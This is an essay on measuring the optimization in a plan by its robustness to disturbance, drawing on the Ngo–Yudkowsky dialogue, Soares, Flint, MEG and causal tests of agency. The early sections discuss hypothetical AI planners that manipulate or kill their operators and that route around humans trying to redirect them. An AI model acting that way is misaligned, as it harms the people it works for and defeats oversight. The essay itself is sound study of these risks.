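# Robustness to disturbance as a measure of the optimization in a plan

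## What does it mean to say that a plan, and not only an agent, carries optimization?

To optimize something usually means to make it better by some measure. Researchers who study agents and artificial intelligence use the word more broadly, for any process that pushes the world into a small set of outcomes that would be unlikely without it. People, cats and chess programs all do this, and the natural place to look for the optimization is inside whatever is acting, in its goals and beliefs or in the machinery that picks its next move. A less familiar idea is that a plan can also carry optimization, even before anyone acts on it. Robustness would be the sign of this. If people who follow the plan get the same result even when the weather, prices or other people's behaviour differ from what its author expected, then something in the plan is helping to bring that result about.

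Suppose a host writes directions for a dinner guest who has never visited the town, and sends them the day before. The directions are the *plan*, a description of what to do that one party gives another to carry out. The host is the *planner*, the person or system that produces the plan. The guest is the *executor*, the person or system that carries it out. The *target* is the set of outcomes that count as success, which here means the guest is at the table by eight o'clock. It is a set because it doesn't matter whether the guest arrives at 7:40 or 7:55, wet or dry.

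The host might write: take the 6:15 train, change at the junction, board the number 4 bus, get off at the ninth stop. That is a *fixed plan*. The host settled every step in advance, and no step depends on anything the guest sees on the way. Or the host might write: take any train before 6:30, and if none is running take the coach from the square; get off at the water tower, and phone if it hasn't appeared within half an hour. That is an *adaptive plan*, or *policy*, which contains instructions for choosing later steps from what the executor observes. A cancelled train is a *disturbance*, a departure from the circumstances the planner counted on, whether at the start or during the journey. (Many authors write "perturbation".)

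Suppose one could run the evening a hundred times, with trains cancelled and buses diverted as often as they really are. The *disturbance set* is the list of these mishaps, with the weight given to each. A plan's *robustness* is the probability that it still reaches the target when the disturbances come from that set. If the guest arrives in time on 60 evenings with the fixed plan and on 95 with the adaptive one, the plans' robustness is 60 and 95 per cent. These figures don't yet show how much the plan contributed, because a guest who grew up in the next village might arrive on 90 evenings with no directions at all. The *baseline* is the probability of reaching the target without the plan, or with a plan picked at random, and only the margin above it can be attributed to the plan.

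### A planner that only writes

The claim that the plan matters in its own right developed in a written conversation between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky over several days in September 2021. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on the dangers of advanced AI. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares moderated. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe, and Ngo was looking for kinds of AI that could do valuable intellectual work without pursuing goals of their own. Yudkowsky asked readers not to treat any one part of the exchange as his main argument, and his remarks about plans are best read as answers to Ngo's questions.

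The word "consequentialism" comes up repeatedly and misleads newcomers. In moral philosophy it names the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Yudkowsky uses it to mean choosing actions for their expected results, good or bad, so a competent burglar is a consequentialist too. According to a comment beneath the transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky, moral consequentialists hold that you *should* base your actions on their consequences, while Yudkowsky's term covers whatever *does* base its actions on them. He was already using the word this way in 2007, with an example about chimpanzees. An experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key in a second locked box, and continues until there are five boxes. A second series of five leads to no food. The chimpanzee then chooses between two starting keys, and it can learn to choose correctly by reasoning backwards from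 the food to the key.

Consequentialism in this sense need not involve such visible reasoning. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human put in one environment gets food, and still gets food when the environment changes. Because the result is the same under different starting conditions, something inside the human must in effect be searching for movements that end in food. His harder case was a cat that hunts mice. Much of the cat's behaviour consists of patterns that fire without any search at that moment, but they all point toward catching the mouse because missed mice have adjusted the cat's brain and evolution adjusted the brains of its ancestors. In both cases, the evidence is a result that holds steady while circumstances vary, though the mechanism may be hard to locate or lie partly in the past.

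Yudkowsky went further and asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. The machine has no beliefs and does not reason. Its outputs would still be at least as dangerous as those of a brilliant planner with the same goal, because which actions lead to more paperclips is a fact about the world, not about anyone's psychology.

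Ngo proposed a system that makes far better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked where the extra safety would come from. If the system designs a molecular machine, the same molecule results whether the system sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person reads the sequence and retypes it into an email. Ngo replied that the visual cortex doesn't choose which objects to recognise for the sake of the consequences, and asked why a planning system couldn't be equally indifferent about which plans it outputs. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that isn't wet, because however the work gets done, "the output is a plan, a path through time".

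The contrast with vision is useful because a correct list of the objects in a room is correct whatever happens next, while a plan is good or bad depending on where it leads. A plan is a selection from the enormous number of things an executor could do. Yudkowsky also imagined a listener who would settle for plans that don't lead to high-scoring outcomes of any kind. He replied that the executor may as well then lie on the ground and twitch, since any result worth preferring to that of random movement is already an outcome to steer toward. Random movement is a baseline here in the sense of the dinner example. The argument proves little about any particular plan, though, because it applies to a bread recipe as much as to a scheme for overthrowing a government, and it doesn't show how much steering each contains.

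### What Yudkowsky conceded, and what Ngo held on to

Ngo still thought that a system that produces plans was different from an agent that tries to reach goals in its own actual situation. The system he described takes a situation and a goal as inputs and outputs a plan that leads from one to the other. Even if nobody is actually in that situation, the plan is consequentialist in the sense that it would work if the situation were real. In the summary he wrote afterwards, Ngo described such a system as doing consequentialist reasoning without itself being a consequentialist.

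Yudkowsky agreed that the hypothetical planner was a coherent thing to describe and try to build. He said it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, and might be safer because it wasn't optimizing our own universe. But he questioned how anyone would get such a system and how long it would stay hypothetical. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments, might reward good plans for imaginary situations and still produce a system with aims beyond those situations, much as natural selection for offspring did not produce animals that explicitly aim to have offspring. A plan that would kill the operators in an imagined situation might kill the real ones too. Anybody can also enter the real world as the hypothetical situation, and the system would then plan for it without any internal change.

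Soares guessed that some future readers would object that describing a plan that would work is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the difference was one line of code. That is fair for software, but he passes quickly over the case where the executor is a person who reads the plan first and may refuse.

A plan can get results by telling its executor how to do the job, and also by manipulating the executor. Ngo called these the cooperative and adversarial components. He granted that they don't differ in kind and that nobody could cleanly separate them, but he thought their proportions might vary a great deal between plans and that training might shift them. For instance, designers could limit the system to a short, high-level description, so that only the broad details get through. He suggested that a planner might be made to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem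 itself and 1 per cent on handling the people who will carry out the plan.

Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good parts. He said that humans draw a sharp line between solving the problem and manipulating the operators, but that the AI has no such line inside it. The paperclip time machine, for example, has no separate part for deceiving bystanders; it emits physical outputs that lead to paperclips. He also argued that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. The share would have to be so small that the system never finishes the thought. He corrected Ngo's summary, which had him claiming that no training method could produce the 99-to-1 split. He claimed only that the first methods people come up with, in the short time he expected them to have, would not produce it. Neither man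 offered measurements, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

Yudkowsky joked that he could already build an agent that very safely outputs a high-level plan for saving the world. His example was a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The plan is safe because it leaves everything to Richard. A short plan is useful only if people can follow it but could not have thought of it themselves. Something must then have worked hard to find it, and Yudkowsky thinks the danger lies in that work. The joke also matters for deciding how much credit a plan deserves for its results. "Be here by eight" is a very robust plan when given to a resourceful guest, but nearly all the robustness comes from the guest.

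*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, from November 2021, returns to the question of having humans carry out an AI's plan. In it, Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discuss Shah's draft summary of the debate. According to the draft, Yudkowsky thought that a system that only states plans might be an improvement, but not a big one, because the risk lies in the plan itself. People can carry out a plan they don't understand toward a goal they never intended, even if no agent wanted that goal. Yudkowsky found this wording too generous. He replied that if the plans are powerful enough for people to save the world with, leaving the execution to people is no significant improvement, and if they are too weak to have large consequences, the AI might as well be a rock. He also thought the remark about there being no agent was confused, and would have preferred to drop the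 word "agent".

Shah thought that, because people have to carry out a written plan, it can end in extinction only if it is complicated enough that they don't notice where it is leading. This seems right, and it conflicts with Yudkowsky's answer less than the tone of the emails suggests. Yudkowsky was talking about the most powerful plans, while Shah was talking about how powerful a plan must be before it becomes dangerous. Both assume that plans differ in how much they can bring about, regardless of who wrote them.

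### Soares's laser

Soares states the thesis most clearly in notes he added a few days after the September sessions, in which he tried to explain what Yudkowsky had meant. One of his two headings is "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He starts from a task that looks very hard, such as saving the world, and observes that if a short series of obvious actions could do it, people could just begin. Success therefore seems to require a long sequence of clever actions that force the course of history into a narrow band. He then supposes that somebody hands you a plan meant to do this. As a smaller example, he takes the narrow band to be the futures in which you are rich and admired, and the plan to be a description of how to found and run a Silicon Valley startup.

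Most likely the plan is no good, and the startup fails. But suppose it would succeed virtually every time anyone tried it. It could hardly predict each competitor by name, so it would have to contain general descriptions of how to spot competition and respond to it. In Soares's version, these include superhumanly good methods for analysing rivals psychologically and exploiting their weaknesses. He infers that the plan contains mechanisms that correct its course only from the fact that it delivers wealth across many situations, whatever obstacles arise. A plan with that property is alarming whoever or whatever produced it. The inference depends on what would happen if people followed the plan, and requires no assumptions about the planner's mind or the particular target. Course correction would serve any target equally well, which for Soares is the root of the worry.

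Soares's other claim is that a plan good enough to work is "pretty consequentialist in practice", which he illustrated with Yudkowsky's image of a laser. Ordinary light scatters because its waves are out of step, while a laser's waves are in step, so its beam can strike a small and distant spot. Soares's example of a scattered plan was the one that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would produce if forced to give a detailed plan for saving the world. It would contain suggestions that ignore circumstances, steps that nobody could take, and actions that undo one another. For example, a plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, loses an orange and gains nothing. Soares argued that if you remove every loop of this kind, the remaining plan looks as though a consistent preference governed it. He added that the mathematics behind this doesn't determine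 which goal the plan pursues.

The laser image combines two properties that a measure of plans should separate. The first is that the steps fit each other, and the second is that the plan still works when circumstances change. The fixed directions to the dinner have the first property, since each connection meets the next with four minutes to spare, but a single cancelled train ruins them. The adaptive directions are looser and get more guests to the dinner. Soares does cover the second property, with lasers that refocus in fog and find their way around mirrors, and he asks what happens when the mirror is a human trying to redirect the plan. But this adds to the picture of light waves in step and doesn't follow from it. Coherent steps are probably necessary for a long plan to succeed even under the expected conditions, but disturbing those conditions reveals only the plan's corrections.

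Soares also used the word "plan" broadly. He wrote that in practice one should picture a system that replans as events unfold, which is easier than foreseeing every contingency. He counted "run this AI that replans autonomously on-the-fly" as a plan, one that likely has the same property insofar as it works. He said the same of a loop in which an AI and people replan and re-evaluate together. He guessed that Ngo might accept most of this but draw the opposite lesson, that people should find ways to save the world with plans that are not like lasers.

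### Narrow relative to what?

One reader responded to the dialogue by saying they were interested in "the history-funnelling property" but confused about it. Possible outcomes exist only in the mind of someone who models the world, while reality happens once, in one way. In what sense, then, can anything funnel history?

The reader saw two ways to define the alternatives that a system narrows down. In the first, an outside observer specifies a set of things that could have happened, and the system funnels history if it reaches a narrow outcome across that set. The reader called this option "robustness" and "behavioural", since it doesn't depend on how the system works inside. In the second, the system has mechanisms, now or in its history, that predict outcomes, evaluate them and choose, and the alternatives are the possibilities in its own model, which need not match anyone else's. The reader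 believed that Yudkowsky mostly meant the second, but found that Soares's talk of plans that "actually funnel history" made more sense on the first.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered with an example of a real funnel. If you find water in a bottle with a narrow neck and none on the table, you can reasonably suspect that somebody used a funnel, even in a deterministic universe. Yudkowsky compared the puzzle to one in thermodynamics. A gas is in one exact arrangement of molecules at any moment, but physicists still say it has high entropy because they count all the arrangements that fit the same coarse description. The count is relative to a description that somebody chose, but it is still useful. The reader then refined the first option, so that the alternatives could be either situations where people have observed the same sort of system or situations that someone only imagines and reasons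 through. The reader also suggested distinguishing systems that choose by expected consequences from systems that are simply effective. Yudkowsky replied that one should forget about the former for now, and understand the work before the engines that do it.

The second option is harder to apply to a written plan than to an animal or a machine. The directions to the dinner contain no model of the evening beyond the contingencies the host wrote into them, even if the host considered others. Suppose the host considered cancelled trains but not a flooded river. The adaptive directions would get the guest to dinner on nearly all of the evenings the host imagined, but on a much smaller share of the evenings listed by someone who has seen the valley flood.

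## Why would surviving disturbance be a sign of aiming at an outcome?

Yudkowsky's inference about the human who still gets food in a changed environment predates AI. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James used the same argument to decide which events psychology should cover. He wanted to tell a mental performance from a mechanical one by watching it.

An obstacle can show whether something is aiming at an outcome or only moving toward it. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if someone covers the poles with a card, the filings press against the card and never travel round its edge. Air bubbles rise through a pail of water, but if someone inverts a jar of water over the pail, they stay trapped under the jar, although a small detour would free them. A frog at the bottom of the pail also swims straight up and meets the glass, but it then searches until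 it finds the rim and gets out. Romeo likewise climbs the wall between him and Juliet. Without the wall, he would move toward her in as straight a line as the filings move toward the magnet, and an onlooker would have no grounds for treating the two cases differently. As James put it, "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", while the path can vary indefinitely.

Disturbance helps distinguish two explanations of a movement. If a fixed push produces the movement, changing the conditions should change where it ends. If the outcome somehow helps to select the movement, changing the conditions should change the movement but not where it ends. Without a disturbance, both explanations predict the same thing, so the observation isn't evidence for either. James's test therefore requires that the result stay the same *and* that the activity change. A boulder that stays in place through a gale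 meets only the first requirement, because its activity doesn't change.

Physiologists had already tried something similar on frogs. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, its right foot wiped the acid off. When they then amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would go on waving the right stump (which did sometimes happen), so the movement must have been meant to remove the acid. James adopted the choice of means as his criterion, but declined to judge whether their conclusion followed. He also warned that digestion and plant growth have useful results that most people attribute to automatic machinery. His caution seems right. The frog's ability to remove the acid with either foot is good evidence of something that corrects errors, but much weaker evidence of a mind, since the frog had no head.

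### Purpose as feedback

James did not explain what kind of machinery could hold an end fixed. An explanation came from work during the Second World War by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between their present state and a goal.

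*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. The definition is admittedly vague, and the paper ties purpose to *negative feedback*, in which an object's remaining error relative to its goal controls what it does next. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself. A clock moves in an orderly way but toward no final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so reaching a goal isn't part of how it works.

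Feedback explains why one mechanism can survive many kinds of disturbance. A torpedo that steers by its error can correct that error whatever its cause. A current, a bent fin and a swerve by the target all create a gap between heading and target, and the same correction closes it, so the designer doesn't have to list these disturbances in advance. In the adaptive directions to the dinner, the instruction to phone if the water tower hasn't appeared works the same way. The guest can follow it without knowing whether the bus broke down or went the wrong way.

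Rosenblueth and his colleagues counted some acts as purposeful even though they couldn't be corrected once under way. Their example was a snake striking at a frog, which they considered purposeful because signals from the frog directed the strike before it began. The strike is too fast for signals from the snake's eyes to alter it, so the snake misses if the frog jumps. Likewise, any aiming in a fixed plan happened beforehand, and the plan can't adjust to later changes.

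Feedback doesn't guarantee success either. They described patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is plainly trying to drink, so a sincere attempt can fail every time. Surviving disturbance is therefore only a sign of aiming, and it is sometimes missing when the aim is there. This matters less for plans than for people. A host may mean well and still give directions that never get anyone to the dinner, but those directions don't make the dinner any more likely to happen, so a measure of the plan should give them no credit.

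### Persistence and plasticity

Feedback in this sense also needs a goal that exists and can send signals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole, where there is no mouse to send any. Other accounts avoid this difficulty because they are based on the pattern of actual and possible successes, not on signals.

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite called this pattern plasticity in *Scientific explanation* (1953). He considered all the sets of circumstances in which a system, starting from a given state, would reach the goal. The larger this collection, the more plastic the system's behaviour. Braithwaite held that the variety of circumstances mattered more than the variety of means. Plasticity is close to the robustness of a plan. The main difference is that it doesn't give each set of circumstances a weight, which would turn the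 collection into a probability.

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff described behaviour as directed to an outcome when an earlier event affects both the behaviour and the surroundings, and the two would have fitted together to produce the outcome over a whole range of such events. A cancelled train changes what transport is available and, through the adaptive directions, what the guest does, so that the guest still reaches the table. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who returned to the subject in 1977, paired plasticity with *persistence*, meaning that changes inside the system compensate for disturbances that would otherwise have kept it from the goal.

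A marble in a bowl seems to have both properties, since it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and comes back if someone pushes it away. Yet nobody thinks it is aiming at anything. Nagel replied by requiring that the disturbance and the compensation be independent, so that the size of one does not fix the size of the other by physical law alone. The marble's displacement up the side determines the restoring force, so no other response is possible. A person in a hot room sweats, but the air temperature alone doesn't determine that, and a body with a damaged nervous system might not sweat at all. Nagel's requirement excludes the marble, but it leaves the problem of deciding which variables count as independent, and people may disagree about that in harder cases.

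### Goals as a way of predicting

In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, an observer assumes that a system has beliefs and goals, works out what it ought to do given those, and predicts that it will do it. On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if this method reliably predicts its behaviour, and there is no further fact to look for inside the system.

A little knowledge of gravity is enough to predict that a marble will go to the bottom, so taking the intentional stance and saying that it wants to be there adds nothing. Dennett made the same point about a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is. Such a description is useful only where it predicts something that would otherwise be hard to predict.

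Disturbance makes behavior hard to predict without knowing the goal behind it. Dennett imagined Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body as he places an order. They would foresee each motion of his fingers but miss that countless other motions would have placed the same order. An observer who knows his goal can say what he would have done if the telephone had been broken. Similarly, a record of a guest's past journeys is a good guide to next Friday only if the trains run as usual, whereas knowing that she is trying to get to dinner also helps predict what she will do when they don't. Attributing a goal to a system therefore implies claims about cases that never occurred, and disturbing the system can test some of them.

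This differs from the idea that a plan's *outcome* survives disturbance. The stance lets us predict that the guest will look for a coach, and that prediction can be correct even if no coach comes that evening.

### The ball and the bottle cap

*The ground of optimization*, a 2020 essay by Alex Flint, returns to defining optimization by outcomes, without referring to minds. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts.

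Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0, measures how fast the error changes as the guess changes, adjusts the guess a little, and repeats. If a programmer pauses it halfway and overwrites the current guess with another number, the next steps move the guess back toward the square root of two, and given enough time the program reaches the same answer, to the last digit. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if altered this way. A satellite that someone nudges stays in its new orbit. Its motion isn't chaotic, but nothing returns it to the old orbit, so it doesn't qualify as an optimizing system.

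Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules in a small region. Flint's definition excludes it, because the target (all the water inside) is no smaller than the set of arrangements from which the system reaches it. A molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, since the cap only keeps in water that is already there.

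Flint accepts that the ball in a valley counts as optimization. Gravity brings the ball to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and after most shoves, but a barrier on the slope stops it for good. If the valley also contains a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance and is a stronger case of optimization. James's example of the card in front of the magnet uses the same test. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees, with the ball alone near the weak end. The robot also adds weaknesses, since changing a single bit of its memory might disable it or even make it move the ball uphill.

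A critical review posted under *The ground of optimization* argues that degrees of robustness are not enough to distinguish agents from other systems. On this view, agency is optimization plus learning, because an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds toward a result without knowing in advance which one it is in. If learning is left out, bacteria and runaway global warming fall into the same category as a dangerous AI. The objection is fair for agents but less damaging to a measure of plans, since one may want to know how strongly a plan pushes toward an outcome before asking whether anything about it counts as an agent.

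For plans, the baseline handles the case of the ball. Suppose the plan is "put the ball down anywhere in the valley". Its robustness against shoves is close to 100 per cent, but a randomly chosen plan for putting the ball down in the valley would do as well, because the robustness comes from the valley. The plan's margin over the baseline is therefore roughly zero.

### Adding a plan to an executor

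Flint's definition applies only to whole systems, which counts against the claim that a *plan* carries optimization. Flint doubts that one can usually say which part of a system does the optimizing. Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for money, since someone without a liver will stop earning any. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, that the liver is necessary to it, and that there is no fact about whether the liver is the part responsible. Asking whether it is would be like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The guest's directions might be like the liver, necessary for the dinner but no more responsible for its success than the train driver.

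In reply to Flint, Rohin Shah suggested an adaptation that can single out one part of a system. He defines a task as an environment together with a target. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment makes the whole an optimizing system for that target. The faster and more robustly the whole reaches the target, the better the object solves the task. An optimizing AI is then a program that solves at least one interesting task, where "interesting" rules out targets such as one particular arrangement of air molecules.

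This applies almost unchanged to a written plan. The environment is the town, the evening's transport and a guest who doesn't know the way. Without the letter, the guest may end up anywhere, but with its adaptive directions, the guest reaches the table from many starting points and after many mishaps. The letter has turned a system that did not converge on the dinner into one that does. It makes no such difference for the guest from the next village, who needs no directions.

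Shah noticed that his definition was too broad. Accounting software plus an accountant forms an optimizing system for correct accounts, although most people wouldn't call the software an optimizing AI. He suggested requiring the whole system to withstand disturbances in any of the human's behaviour. A written plan could never meet that condition, since any directions fail if the guest throws the letter away. A more workable rule for plans would hold the executor's willingness to follow the plan constant. The disturbance set would include, at realistic weights, ordinary lapses such as misreading a line or falling asleep on the bus. The result would then measure the plan's robustness when a certain kind of executor follows it.

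The liver objection can also be answered with Flint's concept of *retargetability*, which is whether a tiny change to a system can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable, because changing a few numbers in its memory makes it put the vase somewhere else just as reliably. A ball in a valley is not. The adaptive directions are retargetable too, because if the host changes the address and the landmark in them, the guest arrives just as reliably at a different house. No small change to a liver makes its owner pursue something other than money. Few parts of the evening can redirect the rest in this way, and that ability is a better reason to give the plan some of the credit than the mere fact that the dinner depends on it.

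### A formula for the stance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. The difficulty is that a goal alone doesn't say how competently the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average score that is possible in the environment. For each one they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects ("maximum entropy" means as random as the constraint allows). This gives a family of imaginary pursuers of the goal, from hopeless to perfect. They then pick the member that best predicts the real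 system, and measure its advantage over blind guessing:

MEG = max over π′ of the average of Σₜ ( log π′(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/nₜ) )

Here π′ is a member of the family, aₜ is the action the real system takes at step t, sₜ is what it observes, and nₜ is the number of actions available to it. The first term is larger when π′ gave the real action a high probability, and the second is the score a random guess would get. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

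Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best predictor is an imaginary mouse that does the same. Its predictions have an average log-probability of −0.50 in natural logarithms, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal with its sign reversed predicts its behaviour perfectly. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system that cannot affect the outcome.

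They also tested the measure in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30 per cent chance that wind carries it one square further up than its chosen move would. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for a cliff square and loses 1 for any other square. In one experiment the agent followed the best policy but made a random move with some fixed probability. Its MEG for the true goal was 2.4 with random moves 10 per cent of the time, 0.95 at 30 per cent and 0.20 at 50 per cent.

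The other experiment kept the agent's policy optimal and made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for the true goal and used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true goal | MEG for the best goal the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
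| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They say the middle column falls because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. Similarly, a guest arriving somewhere in town is weaker evidence of good directions than a guest arriving at the table. The rise at four squares goes slightly against the trend. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its moves better than the true goal does. The search can miss the best function, and it evidently did so in the first row.

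MEG measures how predictable a system's actions are and makes no direct use of whether the outcome survives. Suppose someone nearly always snatches the cheese away, so that running to it succeeds once in a hundred times and running away never does. A mouse that always runs to the cheese still gets the full score of 0.69. If instead a keeper delivers the cheese whatever the mouse does, the outcome is perfectly robust but MEG is zero. Subtracting a baseline would also give zero in that case, but the full score for the mouse that usually fails shows that MEG is closer to a measure of trying. It is better than robustness for recognising a sincere attempt that fails, but a poor substitute for it when the concern is what a plan will bring about.

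The score also depends on the circumstances in which one observes the behaviour. If every train runs on time, a guest with the fixed directions and a guest with the adaptive ones could make the same moves, and MEG would rate them equally. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest computing the score under deliberate interventions, which causal definitions of agency already use. The choice of outcome matters too. Any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model against the text it outputs. The outcome for a written plan must likewise be something in the world rather than the plan's own text.

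Scheffler had raised the related difficulty that one piece of behaviour fits many goals. A guest who walks up the path at 7:40 might want dinner, company or a chance to see the house. Disturbances help to tell these goals apart. If the host moves the dinner to a restaurant and the guest follows, seeing the house was not the goal. But some goals cannot be told apart this way. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's actions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate one, its MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the later one. If the guest can reach the dinner table only through the front door, no test of this kind will show that the guest was aiming for the table rather than the door.

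That is a serious limit for anyone who wants to know what an agent wants. Measuring robustness doesn't require knowing this, because the tester names the target first and scores the plan separately for each target. The directions to the dinner are robust for reaching the table and at least as robust for reaching the front door, and they would work just as well for a burglar who found the letter.

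## How do causal definitions of agency apply to a plan that has already been written?

Robustness measures whether a plan's result stays steady, which is only half of James's test for purpose. It ignores the other half, whether the activity changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on that change. Under this definition, something is an agent if it would follow a different rule of behaviour if its actions had different effects, provided it could find out about the difference. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The firm is therefore an agent and the rock isn't, even if each has the best possible effect.

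Like Dennett's intentional stance, this definition concerns what a system would do in cases that may never occur, but Kenton and colleagues turn that question into an experiment. The experiment is easy to describe for an animal but harder to apply to a plan, because the planner has usually finished before anyone begins to act.

### A mouse on the ice

A *causal graph* is a diagram of what affects what. Each node stands for something that can vary, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. Someone has to make the change deliberately (an *intervention*), because two things can vary together without either affecting the other. A falling barometer predicts rain, but turning its needle by hand doesn't cause rain, so the graph has no arrow from the barometer to the rain.

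In the simplest example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The graph has three nodes in a row, where the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

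A wind-up toy that always rolls right would have the same graph and the same 70 per cent. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues give each node a second node, its *mechanism*, which represents how that part works in general rather than what it does on one occasion. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is (the 0.75), the mechanism for the cheese is how often it lies on the right (the 0.9), and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Researchers who use causal graphs often assume that mechanisms don't affect each other, and here the slipperiness of the ice doesn't affect where the cheese goes. An agent breaks this assumption because its decision rule depends on how the other parts work.

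To test for agency, the experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. Suppose the experimenter first puts the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time. Choosing left now gives the 70 per cent chance of cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese switches, and the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule. The experimenter then restores the cheese's mechanism and changes the ice so that the mouse slides to the wrong side 75 per cent of the time. Left is again the better choice, so the mouse switches, and the experimenter draws an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the decision rule. The toy rolls right in every case, so the experimenter draws no arrows for it and finds no agent.

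Further interventions show what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter instead puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chose, the mouse stops responding to changes in the cheese as well, so it had responded only because its choice made a difference. The test therefore labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as the mouse's goal.

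This test goes further than maximum entropy goal-directedness, which could not show that a guest was aiming for the dinner table rather than the front door. An experimenter could tell the host, before he writes the directions, that dinner will be in the garden and that guests should use the side gate. If the directions change, the front door was only a means. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the graph. If the graph leaves out the table, the test will label the front door as the goal.

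The proof that the procedure finds the right graph also needs strong assumptions. The agent must make the best choice in every altered situation and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to alter each mechanism in a way the agent can respond to. Even then, the test can fail to separate agents who share a goal. In one example, a robot assists a human whose preferences it has to infer, and the procedure counts the two as a single agent. It would presumably do the same with a host and a guest who both want the guest at the table, so this test can't divide the credit between planner and executor.

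### The letter as a thermostat

Kenton and colleagues' thermostat example raises the same difficulty as a written plan, though they don't discuss plans themselves. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in the same way. The training process adapts to how actions affect the world, but the finished system generally doesn't, because its rule for choosing actions is fixed.

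By the same reasoning, the host's letter is not an agent, whether its directions are fixed or adaptive. The adaptive directions tell the guest to take the coach when no train is running, much as a thermostat responds to the temperature. But they would still tell her to take the coach from the square if it now went to the coast. An adaptive plan can change the executor's steps according to what she observes without changing the rule that links the two. The letter would come closer to agency if it also told her to check where the coach goes and work out another route if necessary, though she would then do much of the adapting herself.

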